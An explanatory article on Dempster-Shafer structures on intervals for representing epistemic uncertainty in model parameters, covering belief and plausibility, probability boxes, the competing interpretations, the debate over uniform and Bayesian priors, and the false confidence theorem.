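# Dempster-Shafer structures on intervals: representing lack of knowledge about a model's parameters and propagating it to the model's output

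## Uncertain parameters and two kinds of uncertainty

A Dempster-Shafer structure on closed intervals describes partial knowledge of a number's value. It is a list of intervals, each assigned a share of the evidence, called its mass. The idea comes from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, and is used in engineering risk analysis. A computer model of a reactor or a waste store needs a value for every parameter, but for some parameters people can give only a range.

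### The task

The model is y = f(x), where x stands for the parameters, y for the result of interest, and f for the calculation that leads from x to y. The parameters are the numbers the model needs before it can run, such as the strength of a steel or the permeability of a rock. Sometimes f is a one-line formula, but in the work that prompted these methods it is more often a large program. Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues, who set out test problems for the field in *Challenge problems* (2004), had in mind codes of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, where a single run can take hours or days on the fastest computers. They treat such a code as a black box because people know very little about how it maps inputs to outputs. The code is also deterministic, so the same x always gives the same y.

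A model can have many uncertain parameters. *A Sampling-Based Computational Strategy for the Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2006) cites American studies with 130 to 140 uncertain inputs for each of five nuclear power plants, about 60 for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico), and about 250 for the repository then proposed at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

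We usually want to know whether y passes a limit, such as the temperature at which a seal melts. If x is uncertain then so is y, and the answer has to be a probability or something weaker.

Uncertainty can also come from f. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, count the assumptions behind the equations and the errors of the numerical solution as sources alongside the inputs. Even a correct treatment of x does not account for these assumptions and errors.

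### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Risk analysts divide uncertainty into two kinds. One kind, aleatory uncertainty, comes from random variation in the system, and more study does not remove it. Helton and colleagues give the example of the weather at the time of an accident in a chemical plant, where analysts cannot determine beforehand which way the wind will blow.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about a quantity, and more evidence can reduce it. An example is the pressure at which a specific reactor containment, the shell that keeps radioactive material in, will fail. That pressure presumably has one value, but nobody knows it. Nobody wants to make the real containment fail to find out, but tests on the materials or on a scale model would narrow the range.

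The word aleatory comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and epistemic from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025). Aleatory uncertainty is also called variability, or stochastic, inherent, irreducible, Type I or Type A uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is also called ignorance, or subjective, reducible, state-of-knowledge, Type II or Type B uncertainty. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) call it incertitude in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*.

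The name "irreducible" is slightly misleading. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) points out that more data improve the estimated distribution but do not reduce the variability itself. For example, a longer weather record gives a better estimate of how often the wind blows from the north, but the wind remains just as variable.

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, place the two kinds in different owners. Aleatory uncertainty is a property of the structure, while epistemic uncertainty belongs to the observer who analyses it. Their simplest example is a structure with a random strength and a random load, which fails when the load exceeds the strength. Both follow normal distributions. The strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, the load mean 20 and standard deviation 4, and the probability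 of failure is

Φ(−(50 − 20) / √(10² + 4²)) ≈ 0.0027,

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in the brackets. The result is a single number only because the calculation takes all four inputs as exactly right. Suppose the engineers know merely that the mean strength lies somewhere between 45 and 55. The same formula then gives anything from about 0.0006 to about 0.010. The figure of 0.0027 describes a population of structures, of which some 27 in 10,000 fail. The spread from 0.0006 to 0.010 describes the engineers, and more strength tests would shrink it without making any structure stronger.

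The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is no longer controversial as a starting point. *The NASA and DNV Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Agrell, Crespo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public exercise set by the American space agency and a Norwegian safety-assurance company, calls it generally accepted. But Li and colleagues still find many authors who mix the two kinds in their reliability calculations.

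### Why one quantity can carry either label

Roy and Oberkampf illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with a factory that makes parts with a nominal length of half a metre. A specific part has one length, unknown until someone measures it accurately, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic. Across everything the process produces, lengths vary from part to part, and a distribution describes them. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy make the same distinction for the mass of a manufactured element in *The NASA Langley Multidisciplinary Uncertainty Quantification Challenge*. If the factory has measured only three parts, the uncertainty about the length of its parts in general is of both kinds, because the lengths vary and nobody yet knows how.

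How uncertainty is classified also depends on the choice of model. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, written by a National Academies panel that reviewed guidance on earthquake hazard, compares two ways of modelling earthquakes near a site in the eastern United States. One treats them as random events with a uniform rate over a region. The other represents individual faults, whose number, location and state of stress are all uncertain. Because little is known about these faults, both models give about the same total uncertainty about future earthquakes and about the same mean hazard, but the epistemic part of the uncertainty is much greater in the model with faults. The panel concludes that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately lack of knowledge.

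The panel also doubts that decision makers need the distinction. It argues that a rational person should bet on a coin the same way before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, and after the coin has landed but is still hidden, when the uncertainty is epistemic. That seems right for a single bet on a coin that everybody takes to be fair, but the argument is weaker when someone could study the unknown first. The panel accepts this in one case. If new research may raise the estimated hazard during a plant's lifetime and force an expensive retrofit, it says the present decision should allow for that.

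In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. They defend the labels on practical grounds, because the labels show where further work could help. They add that an epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on each other. For example, if ten beams come from one batch of steel of unknown strength, a weak batch weakens all ten. An analyst who treats the ten strengths as independent will underestimate the chance that several beams fail together.

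Even specialists disagree about borderline cases. In *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, an email exchange among risk analysts, Kaizer (2020) held that a given sensor has its own aleatory uncertainty, which an engineer can lower only by switching to a different sensor. Scott Ferson, another participant, replied that a sensor's noise is epistemic because averaging repeated readings reduces it. He conceded, though, that the noise does count as random variation across repeated readings of one fixed object. He compared trying to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in detail to dividing ice from snow.

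The labels therefore hold only within a given analysis, and the analyst has to fix the question and the model before assigning them. The clearest candidates for an interval are parameters that, within the analysis, have a single value that the analyst does not know. Agrell and colleagues define an epistemic variable this way, as one that can take any fixed value within a bounded set.

### Distributions and intervals

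A cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives for every value x the probability that a quantity X comes out at or below it:

F(x) = Prob(X ≤ x).

F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x grows and never falls. If F(0.501) = 0.9 for the factory's parts, then 90 per cent of them are at most 0.501 metres long and the other 10 per cent are longer. Most risk analyses use the complement, 1 − F(x), called the complementary CDF or CCDF, to answer the question that Helton and colleagues phrase as "How likely is it to be this bad or worse?"

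An interval [a, b] represents much less knowledge than a probability distribution, only that the value lies between a and b. Suppose engineers know only that a containment fails at some pressure between 6 and 10 bar. A uniform distribution over this range would give a probability of one quarter that it fails at 7 bar or below. With the interval alone, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because every CDF that rises from 0 to 1 between 6 and 10 bar is consistent with what the engineers know. Outside this range the outcome is certain, so the containment holds at 5 bar and has failed by 11 bar.

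Helton and colleagues stress the difference between these two descriptions. A uniform distribution assumes that the value has an even chance of lying in the lower half of the range, an assumption that an interval does not require. Analysts have long disagreed about whether probability should nevertheless be used to represent ignorance. A Dempster-Shafer structure is intermediate between an interval and a distribution. It divides the evidence among several intervals and gives a lower bound (belief) and an upper bound (plausibility) on a probability.

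### Monte Carlo propagation

Given a CDF for every parameter, the usual way to find the uncertainty in y is Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and looks up the parameter value at which F equals u. It does this for each parameter (jointly, if the parameters depend on each other), runs the model on these values and stores y. After N repetitions, the share of runs in which y exceeds the limit is an estimate of the probability of exceeding it, and the sorted outputs give an approximate CDF of y.

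The method can treat the model as a black box. With independent draws, an estimated probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which does not depend on the number of parameters. At p = 0.5, a thousand runs give a standard error of about 0.016. Rare events require many more runs for a useful estimate. At p = 0.001, a thousand runs produce one exceedance on average, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of p takes roughly 100,000 runs. If each run takes an hour and they are done one after the other, that is more than eleven years of computing. Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into slices of equal probability and draws once from each, often gives more precise estimates from a small sample.

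Monte Carlo simulation also needs a distribution for every parameter, and an interval doesn't provide one. An analyst can pick values from an interval and run the model on them, but as Roy and Oberkampf note, each sample is only a possible value, with no probability attached. To get probabilities for the output, the analyst has to assume a distribution over the interval. Warren (2015), in *Computing with Epistemic Uncertainty*, reports that many authors who ran simulations on the problems from *Challenge problems* assumed a uniform distribution across each interval.

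Suppose a model adds two parameters, each known only to lie between 0 and 1. Assuming that they are independent and uniformly distributed gives a probability of 0.02 that the total exceeds 1.8. From the intervals alone, we know only that the total lies between 0 and 2, and we have no reason to prefer 0.02 to any other probability.

### The order of the work

For each parameter, the analyst first decides whether intervals with masses suit the evidence better than a distribution does. The analyst then builds the interval structures from measurements, experts' estimates or both, and combines them across parameters. One interval from each parameter makes a box, and the mass of the box depends on what the analyst knows or assumes about dependence between the parameters.

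To propagate the uncertainty, the analyst finds the smallest and largest y that the model can produce in each box and assigns the box's mass to the resulting output interval. This step can take far more computation than Monte Carlo simulation. Ten parameters with three intervals each make 59,049 boxes, and each box needs its own search. Finally, the analyst adds up masses to bound the probability that y passes the limit, and decides whether the bounds are tight enough to act on.

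Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues wrote a set of test problems for a 2002 workshop at Sandia National Laboratories so that researchers could compare their methods on the same numbers. One small problem in the set is y = (a + b)^a, where the parameters a and b are poorly known. In *Approximate Interval Method for Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation*, Terejanu, Singla and colleagues (2011) treat values of y above 1.7 as unsafe and ask how probable they are.

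## What a Dempster-Shafer structure on intervals says

### Intervals with masses

An ordinary discrete distribution puts probability on single values, such as one sixth on each face of a die. A Dempster-Shafer structure puts its masses on sets of values, in this case closed intervals:

{([l₁, u₁], m₁), ([l₂, u₂], m₂), …, ([lₙ, uₙ], mₙ)}.

The interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] includes both its lower end lᵢ and its upper end uᵢ. Every mass mᵢ is positive, and the masses add up to one. An interval with a mass is called a focal element. Much of the literature calls the assignment of masses a basic probability assignment.

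Each mass belongs to its interval as a whole, not to any part of it. Focal elements may also overlap, which Ferson and colleagues regard as the fundamental difference from traditional probability theory.

Terejanu and colleagues give a small example:

{([1, 4], 2/3), ([3, 6], 1/3)}.

Two thirds of the evidence places an unknown number X between 1 and 4, and one third places it between 3 and 6.

### Belief and plausibility

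An event is a claim about X, such as X ≤ 5, or equivalently the set of values that make the claim true. For an event A, two sums measure the support:

Bel(A) = the sum of mᵢ over all focal elements that lie wholly inside A,

Pl(A) = the sum of mᵢ over all focal elements that share at least one value with A.

Bel(A) is the belief in A and Pl(A) its plausibility. In the example, [1, 4] lies inside the event X ≤ 5, while [3, 6] overlaps the event but extends beyond it, so the belief that X is at most 5 is 2/3 and the plausibility is 1. For X ≤ 3.5, the belief is 0 because both intervals extend above 3.5, and the plausibility is 1 because both start below it.

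An interval counts toward the plausibility of an event if the two share even one value. The interval [1, 4] shares only the value 4 with the event X ≥ 4, but that is enough to make the plausibility of X ≥ 4 equal to 1. The plausibility of X > 4 is 1/3, because [1, 4] contains no value above 4. Analysts who work with safety limits should therefore decide whether a value exactly at the limit counts as a failure.

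Belief and plausibility are linked by the formula

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A),

since every focal element either shares a value with A or lies wholly outside it.

The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one, but the beliefs in them can add up to less. In the example, the beliefs in X ≤ 3.5 and X > 3.5 are both 0, because every interval has values on both sides of 3.5, so none of the evidence establishes or rules out either claim. The belief in X ≤ 5 is 2/3 and the belief in X > 5 is 0. The missing third is the mass of [3, 6], the only interval that extends across 5. In general, the missing amount is Pl(A) − Bel(A), the mass of the evidence that neither establishes A nor rules it out.

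In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) says that readers were attracted to his theory partly because it represents ignorance as zero belief on both sides of a question. A probability of one half on each side could describe a coin that many tosses have shown to be fair, or a question about which nobody knows anything. The beliefs differ, with one half on each side for the coin and zero on each side for the unknown question.

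For the same reason, beliefs in separate parts of an event need not add up to the belief in the whole. The belief that X lies in [1, 4] is 2/3. If we split this range at 2, the belief in each part is 0, because neither part contains a whole focal element.

### Cumulative functions and the mean

Most risk questions concern a limit, so the most useful events have the form X ≤ x. The cumulative belief function gives the belief in X ≤ x for every x, and the cumulative plausibility function gives the plausibility. For intervals, both need only the end points:

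CBF(x) = the sum of mᵢ over all intervals with uᵢ ≤ x,

CPF(x) = the sum of mᵢ over all intervals with lᵢ ≤ x.

The plausibility rises by mᵢ when x reaches the lower end of an interval, and the belief rises by the same amount when x reaches the upper end. In the example this gives:

| x | Belief that X ≤ x | Plausibility that X ≤ x |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| from 1 to just below 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
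| from 3 to just below 4 | 0 | 1 |
| from 4 to just below 6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 1 |

The belief that X exceeds a limit x is 1 − CPF(x), the total mass of the intervals that lie wholly above x. The plausibility is 1 − CBF(x), the total mass of the intervals that lie at least partly above x. For a limit of 4.5, the belief is thus 0 and the plausibility is 1/3. In the test problem y = (a + b)^a, we need the belief and plausibility that y exceeds 1.7.

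The structure also bounds the mean of X. The mean is lowest if every mass sits at the lower end of its interval, and highest if every mass sits at the upper end:

lowest mean = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3,

highest mean = 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 6 = 14/3.

The same idea gives lower and upper bounds on the mean of any bounded function of X. For the lower bound, Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, takes the function's smallest value over each focal element and averages these values, weighted by mass. The upper bound uses the largest values.

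The spread of X is much less certain. Both intervals contain 3.5, so X could always be 3.5, with a variance of zero. The largest variance the structure allows is 50/9, or about 5.6, which occurs when X is 1 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3.

### Plain intervals and ordinary distributions as special cases

A structure with a single interval of mass 1 is the same as a plain interval. For the containment that fails somewhere between 6 and 10 bar, the structure is {([6, 10], 1)}. Failure at 7 bar or below then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

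At the other extreme, every focal element is a single point, an interval whose two ends coincide. Each point is either inside an event or outside it, so belief and plausibility are equal for every event, and the structure is an ordinary discrete distribution. For example, the structure {([1, 1], 1/6), …, ([6, 6], 1/6)} represents a roll of a fair die. A finite structure can only approximate a continuous distribution, but the approximation can be close if it uses many points with small masses.

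Between these extremes, a structure can mix points, narrow intervals and wide ones, so it can represent both precise and vague evidence about the same parameter.

### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, consists of two functions that never fall as x grows, a lower bound F̲ and an upper bound F̄ on an unknown CDF:

F̲(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F̄(x) for every x.

Every CDF between the two bounds belongs to the box. In 1990, Robert Williamson and Tom Downs described these bounds and gave algorithms for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing quantities known only through such bounds.

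Every structure on intervals yields one p-box, with the cumulative belief function as its lower bound and the cumulative plausibility function as its upper bound. Ferson and colleagues also give a graphical method for constructing a structure from a p-box. They plot the two bounds as step functions and draw a horizontal line from every corner of one bound across to the other. The lines cut the area between the bounds into rectangles. The left and right sides of each rectangle are the ends of a focal element, and its height is the mass. In the example, the only line inside the area is at a height of 2/3. The rectangle below it runs from 1 to 4 and has height 2/3, and the rectangle above it runs from 3 to 6 and has height 1/3, so the method recovers the original structure.

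If the bounds are smooth curves, the analyst cuts the area between them into slices of equal height. Ferson and colleagues use 100 slices as their standard, each with a mass of 0.01. The result approximates the p-box, and more slices make the approximation more accurate.

The recipe does not always lead back to the starting point. Ferson and colleagues compare a staggered structure with a nested one:

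staggered: {([1, 3], 0.5), ([2, 4], 0.5)},

nested: {([1, 4], 0.5), ([2, 3], 0.5)}.

The staggered structure has the intervals [1, 3] and [2, 4], and the nested one has [1, 4] and [2, 3], each interval with a mass of 0.5. The cumulative functions depend only on the lower ends, the upper ends and their masses, which are the same for both structures, so the two have the same p-box. But the belief that X lies in [2, 3] is 0.5 for the nested structure and 0 for the staggered one, because neither staggered interval fits inside that range. Slicing the p-box returns the staggered structure in either case, because it pairs the lowest lower end with the lowest upper end.

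*Approximate Representations of Random Intervals for Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification in Engineering Modeling* (Joslyn and Ferson, 2004) adds a third structure with the same p-box. This structure assigns a mass of 0.25 to each of the four intervals, so with the numbers used here, the belief in [2, 3] is 0.25. A p-box therefore corresponds to a class of structures.

The conversion loses track of which lower end goes with which upper end. Suppose X is 1.5 half of the time and 3.5 the other half. That distribution lies within the shared p-box and fits the staggered structure, but it contradicts the nested one, under which X falls between 2 and 3 at least half of the time.

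This loss doesn't matter when the question is whether X is below a limit, or for the bounds on its mean, because these depend only on the intervals' end points. Ferson and colleagues conjectured that p-boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures are essentially equivalent for risk analysis, and for such questions they are. The loss matters when the question is whether X lies in a range, and a model can turn a question about a limit on its output into one about a range of X. For example, if y = (X − 2.5)², then y is at most 0.25 exactly when X lies in [2, 3]. The nested structure gives this a belief of 0.5, but the p-box alone gives 0. An analyst should keep the original intervals if the model both rises and falls over the range of a parameter.

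### Origins

In the 1960s Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, looked for a way to draw conclusions about a parameter from data without first assuming a probability distribution for the parameter. For some kinds of data, his method gave only a lower and an upper probability. He set out the general theory in 1967 and treated random intervals the following year.

Glenn Shafer attended Dempster's course in 1971 and, as he recalls, asked why the same calculus should not be used for evidence unrelated to statistics. In his dissertation he renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief". His 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, made the theory widely known, especially in engineering and artificial intelligence, but probabilists and traditional statisticians never fully accepted it.

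In 1986, Ronald Yager worked out how to do arithmetic with Dempster-Shafer structures on the real line and used their cumulative belief and plausibility functions as bounds on a distribution. Engineers began to use these tools seriously when Sandia National Laboratories started publishing reports on them, including one by Ferson and colleagues with a 2002 report number.

### A random interval

The formulas do not settle what a mass of 2/3 is two thirds of. On Dempster's account, chance selects an interval instead of a number, and the mass is the probability of selecting it. The belief in A is then the probability that the selected interval lies wholly inside A. In symbols, let ω be the outcome of a chance process with known probabilities P, and let Γ(ω) be the set of values of X that are compatible with ω. Then

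Bel(A) = P(Γ(ω) lies inside A).

Joslyn and Ferson use this interpretation for engineering models, taking the masses from a record of observed intervals. Suppose an inspector measures many parts with a crude gauge. Two thirds of the readings are "between 1 and 4" and the rest are "between 3 and 6". The masses are these shares, 2/3 and 1/3. If the gauge is reliable, the share of these parts with a true value of at most 5 is between 2/3 and 1.

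The picture is harder to apply to a parameter with one fixed value, such as the pressure at which a specific containment fails. Any randomness then has to lie in how the evidence was produced, because the masses don't describe a population of containments.

### A weight of evidence

In Shafer's reading, the randomness is in whether the source is reliable. *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* gives the example of a witness, Betty, who reports that a tree fell on Shafer's car. In his experience, nine out of ten witnesses like her are reliable. If she is reliable, the tree fell. If she isn't, her report is no evidence either way. A mass of 0.9 therefore goes to "fell" and the remaining 0.1 to "fell or did not fall". The belief that the tree fell is 0.9, and the belief that it did not is 0, because doubts about Betty are no evidence that the car is safe.

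For structures with several focal elements, Shafer compares the evidence to a coded message. Someone who knows the truth composes a true message about X, and a second person encodes it with a code drawn at random from a known list. We see the encoded message and know the chance of each code, but not which one was used. In the interval example, decoding the message with codes whose chances total 2/3 gives "X is between 1 and 4", and decoding it with the others gives "X is between 3 and 6". Assigning these masses means judging that the real evidence is about as strong as such a message would be. This makes sense for a fixed parameter because X itself need not vary.

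Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, restates belief in a claim A as a "probability of provability", the probability that the evidence suffices to prove A. A claim and its negation can then both have a belief of 0 because the evidence may prove neither. Philippe Smets went further than Shafer and denied that beliefs need any underlying probability model. Pearl regretted this in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* because he saw such models as the only link between beliefs and experience.

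### Bounds on an unknown probability

Many engineers and computer scientists read the two numbers as limits on a probability that they do not know exactly:

Bel(A) ≤ Prob(A) ≤ Pl(A).

We obtain every distribution that satisfies these inequalities by spreading each mass over its own interval in every possible way. In the example, the probability of X ≤ 3.5 is 1 if both masses go to 3.5, and 0 if they go to 4 and 6. The name "lower probability" comes from this reading. Pearl counts Henry Kyburg, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern among its supporters, and Terejanu and colleagues adopt it for the test problem. In *Uncertainty measures*, Cuzzolin (2021) calls the same set of distributions a credal set.

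A fixed parameter may have no frequency for the lower and upper probabilities to bound. Peter Walley, who developed a general theory of imprecise probability, interpreted these probabilities in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if X ≤ 5 and nothing otherwise. A person whose lower and upper probabilities for X ≤ 5 are 2/3 and 1 would pay up to 2/3 for the ticket and would not sell it for less than 1.

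From the start, Shafer resisted reading belief functions as probability bounds, and he writes that he chose the name "belief functions" to distinguish the two. He accepts that every belief function is the lower limit of some family of distributions, but objects that the family often has no meaning. The figure of 0.9 is a frequency among witnesses, who testify about all sorts of things, not among occasions on which somebody reports a tree on his car. One could invent a long series of such occasions, but they would have nothing to do with the evidence. In such cases he calls the family "a purely mathematical construct".

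He also points out that a bound on a frequency assumes there is a correct frequency, and therefore a correct class of similar cases to count. The inspector's parts form such a class, but a containment of a unique design may not belong to one. Walley's betting interpretation avoids this difficulty, but Shafer finds it incomplete as a theory of evidence because it does not specify what evidence justifies the prices.

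Pearl came to agree that the family of distributions has no conceptual significance, but he drew a less favourable conclusion about belief functions. His main complaint is that belief measures an odd quantity. An engineer diagnosing a circuit wants to know how probable it is that a component is faulty. Belief gives the probability that the component must be faulty because there is no other explanation, and an engineer who chose repairs by that number could replace the wrong parts. Shafer replied that the probability the engineer wants sometimes does not exist, because nobody can construct it convincingly from the evidence. Pearl allows that the probability that something must be true is sometimes the right one to use. For example, a project manager may want to know how likely shortages are to force a change of design.

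Pearl also objects that some knowledge can't be expressed by any Dempster-Shafer structure. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and we know only that each has a probability of at most 1/2. Each event should then have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2. Since the first event has a plausibility of 1/2, the belief in "the second or the third" must also be 1/2. Neither of those events has any mass on its own, because each has a belief of 0, so the pair must have a mass of 1/2. The same holds for the other two pairs, so the masses add up to 3/2 instead of 1.

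Pearl concedes that people seldom know bounds like these so precisely. He considers it more common to know that two events each have a probability of 1/2 but not how they depend on each other. Each of the four combinations of the two events could have a probability of 0, so none may have any mass of its own. Yet each event and each negation needs a belief of 1/2, which would take a total mass of 2. This is a problem for engineers, who often know something about each parameter separately but nothing about their dependence.

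Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, trace many of the theory's reported problems to a confusion between two views of belief functions. On the first, a belief function generalises probability: we know the probabilities of only some events, and the belief in an event A is the largest probability we can guarantee for it. On the second, a belief function represents evidence, which changes the probabilities someone already held. Updating a belief on new information makes sense on the first view, but Dempster's rule, a formula for merging structures from separate sources, makes sense only on the second. An analyst who reads belief and plausibility as bounds on a frequency therefore needs some other justification for merging two experts' structures by that rule.

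## Deciding whether a parameter needs intervals with masses or a probability distribution

An analyst who knows only a parameter's range can put a uniform distribution over that range and run a Monte Carlo simulation without using a Dempster-Shafer structure. Risk analysts have argued since at least the 1990s about whether this is a mistake.

### The case against the uniform distribution

Laplace held that someone with no reason to prefer one value to another should treat all values as equally probable, a rule later writers called the principle of insufficient reason. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, objected that ignorance and variability need separate treatment, and that the usual simulations often require assumptions nobody can justify.

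Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, describes a problem he put to a mailing list of risk analysts. A number A lies between 0.2 and 0.4, a number B lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nobody knows anything else about them. He asked what could be said about the product AB. About two thirds of the 55 people who answered multiplied the end points and got the interval [0.06, 0.2]. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic approach, in most cases a simulation with uniform distributions. With independent draws, the simulation makes products in the middle of the range much more probable than products near 0.06 or 0.2. Ferson objects that nothing in the problem justifies this, because for all anyone knows, the product is always 0.2.

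The effect grows with the number of parameters. Take ten numbers and suppose we know only that each lies between 0 and 1. Their sum then lies somewhere in [0, 10]. With independent uniform distributions, the probability that the sum exceeds 8 is

(2¹⁰ − 10) / 10! = 1,014 / 3,628,800 ≈ 0.00028,

or about 0.03 per cent. The analyst started out knowing almost nothing about the ten numbers and is now nearly certain that their sum is at most 8.

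Most of this certainty comes from assuming independence. If the ten numbers are always equal, and each is still uniform, the probability rises to 0.2. No dependence between the numbers can raise it above 0.4 while each is uniform. If we know only the intervals, the probability could be anything up to 1.

A uniform distribution also depends on how the analyst writes the parameter. Suppose an analyst knows only that a resistance x lies between 1 and 2 ohms. A uniform distribution on x gives a probability of 0.5 that x is at most 1.5. A uniform distribution on the conductance 1/x, which lies between 0.5 and 1, gives 0.67, and one on the logarithm of x gives 0.58, although the information is the same in all three cases. Intervals don't have this problem, because "x lies in [1, 2]" and "1/x lies in [0.5, 1]" are the same statement.

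The choice matters even when only one input is an interval. In another of Ferson's examples, A lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and B has a lognormal distribution with median 5. A simulation with a uniform distribution for A gives a probability of about 15 per cent that AB is below 1. The true probability could be as high as 50 per cent, because if A is 0.2, AB is below 1 whenever B is below its median.

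Ferson concedes that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single fixed number, and aims his criticism at risk analyses that read the result as a frequency. This is a large concession, since many of the parameters that need intervals are fixed numbers. But the examples of the ten numbers and the resistance are just as awkward for someone who reads probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency.

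### The Bayesian answer

Bayesians use probability for degrees of belief, so they can give a distribution to a fixed quantity such as the failure pressure of one containment. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) responded to the Sandia test problems by arguing that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and that the problems are unlike the information analysts can realistically get from experts. An engineer who offers a range of 6 to 10 bar can usually say more when asked, for instance whether failure is more likely near 8 bar than near 6. On this view, the hard part is elicitation, or turning what experts know into probabilities. Ferson had faced a similar objection in 1996. He agreed that analysts often know more than a range, but thought that a problem giving only a range still deserved a defensible answer.

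The traditional argument that degrees of belief must be probabilities is that if someone's prices for bets break the rules of probability, an opponent can combine the bets so that the person loses money whatever happens. This assumes that the person will either buy or sell each bet at a single price. If the person has separate buying and selling prices, as in Walley's theory, they can decline to trade at prices in between and can avoid a certain loss. The argument therefore shows that single prices should follow the rules of probability, but not that people must have single prices.

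A Bayesian can also answer the examples directly, by objecting to the particular distributions, which assume that the ten unknown numbers are independent. That is a strong assumption. If nine turned out to be above 0.9, and the ten had anything in common, most people would expect the tenth to be high too. In Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's example, the ten beams have something in common because they come from one batch of steel.

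A hierarchical prior expresses such knowledge by adding a distribution for whatever the parameters share. In a very simple version, there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten numbers are equal and a 90 per cent chance that they are independent. The probability that the sum exceeds 8 is then

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.00028 ≈ 0.020,

about seventy times the earlier figure. The 10 per cent is itself a guess, so the analyst should vary it. As it goes from 0 to 100 per cent, the answer goes from 0.03 per cent to 20 per cent. An analyst who reports that range has told the reader honestly how little the evidence settles.

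Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) point out that an expert whose beliefs are elicited makes only a few statements, such as a median and some other quantiles, and that many distributions agree with them. Analysts usually fit a distribution from a convenient family, which ignores all the others that would fit. An analyst who instead carries every fitting distribution through the model will get a lower and an upper bound on each output probability. A thorough Bayesian sensitivity analysis can therefore give results close to those of a Dempster-Shafer structure. Analysts still disagree about whether to average over the distributions, which requires weights for them, or to report the bounds.

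For Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, calling a parameter epistemic is a modelling choice. An analyst who makes that choice still has to decide whether to represent the parameter with masses on intervals or with a probability distribution.

### The false confidence theorem

In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) make a different argument against probability, based on how often a method misleads its users.

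Their example is the risk that two objects in orbit collide. Operators estimate how far apart the objects will be at their closest approach, using tracking data with random errors. Let R be the combined radius of the two objects and S the standard deviation of the error in each of the two directions that matter. The standard method treats the true displacement as normally distributed around the estimate and calculates the probability that it is smaller than R. This probability is highest when the estimate points to a direct hit, and even then it is only

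1 − exp(−R² / 2S²).

If S is ten times R, the calculated probability of a collision is at most 0.5 per cent. The analyst is therefore at least 99.5 per cent confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the data show and even if the satellites are about to collide. Worse data increase S, which raises that confidence further. Engineers call this probability dilution. It is a practical problem because satellites are metres across, while the errors are usually hundreds of metres.

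Operators know about dilution and act on small probabilities. At the time, the NASA group that assesses these encounters treated any with a collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold flags 91 per cent of head-on collisions if S is ten times R, 65 per cent if S is twenty times R, and none if S is more than about 34 times R.

The theorem generalises the example. Let θ be the true value of the parameter and X the random data. For any data x, the method produces a probability density over the possible values of the parameter, and the density has a finite peak (except perhaps for data that occur with probability zero). Let Bel_x(A) be the probability that this density gives to a set A. Then for every θ, and for every α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ such that

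Prob(Bel_X(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p.

The outer probability refers to repeated draws of the data with θ fixed. However strictly we define "almost always" and "close to one", there is some false claim to which the method will almost always give a probability close to one.

To prove this, let η be a number large enough that the peak of the density is at most η with probability at least p, and let B be a small region around the true value θ with volume α/η. Whenever the peak is at most η, B has a probability of at most η × α/η = α, so everything outside B has a probability of at least 1 − α, although θ is inside B. For example, take one measurement with a normal error of standard deviation 1 and a flat prior. The density never rises above 0.4, so an interval of width 0.125 around θ never has a probability above 5 per cent, and the false claim that θ lies outside it always has a probability of at least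 95 per cent.

The last step of the proof needs additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one. Beliefs don't obey this rule, so a low belief in B does not force a high belief in everything else. Additivity is not the whole story, though, since a structure that is only slightly non-additive can mislead almost as badly. Balch and colleagues therefore adopt a criterion from Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu. For every false claim A and every α, it requires

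Prob(Bel_X(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α.

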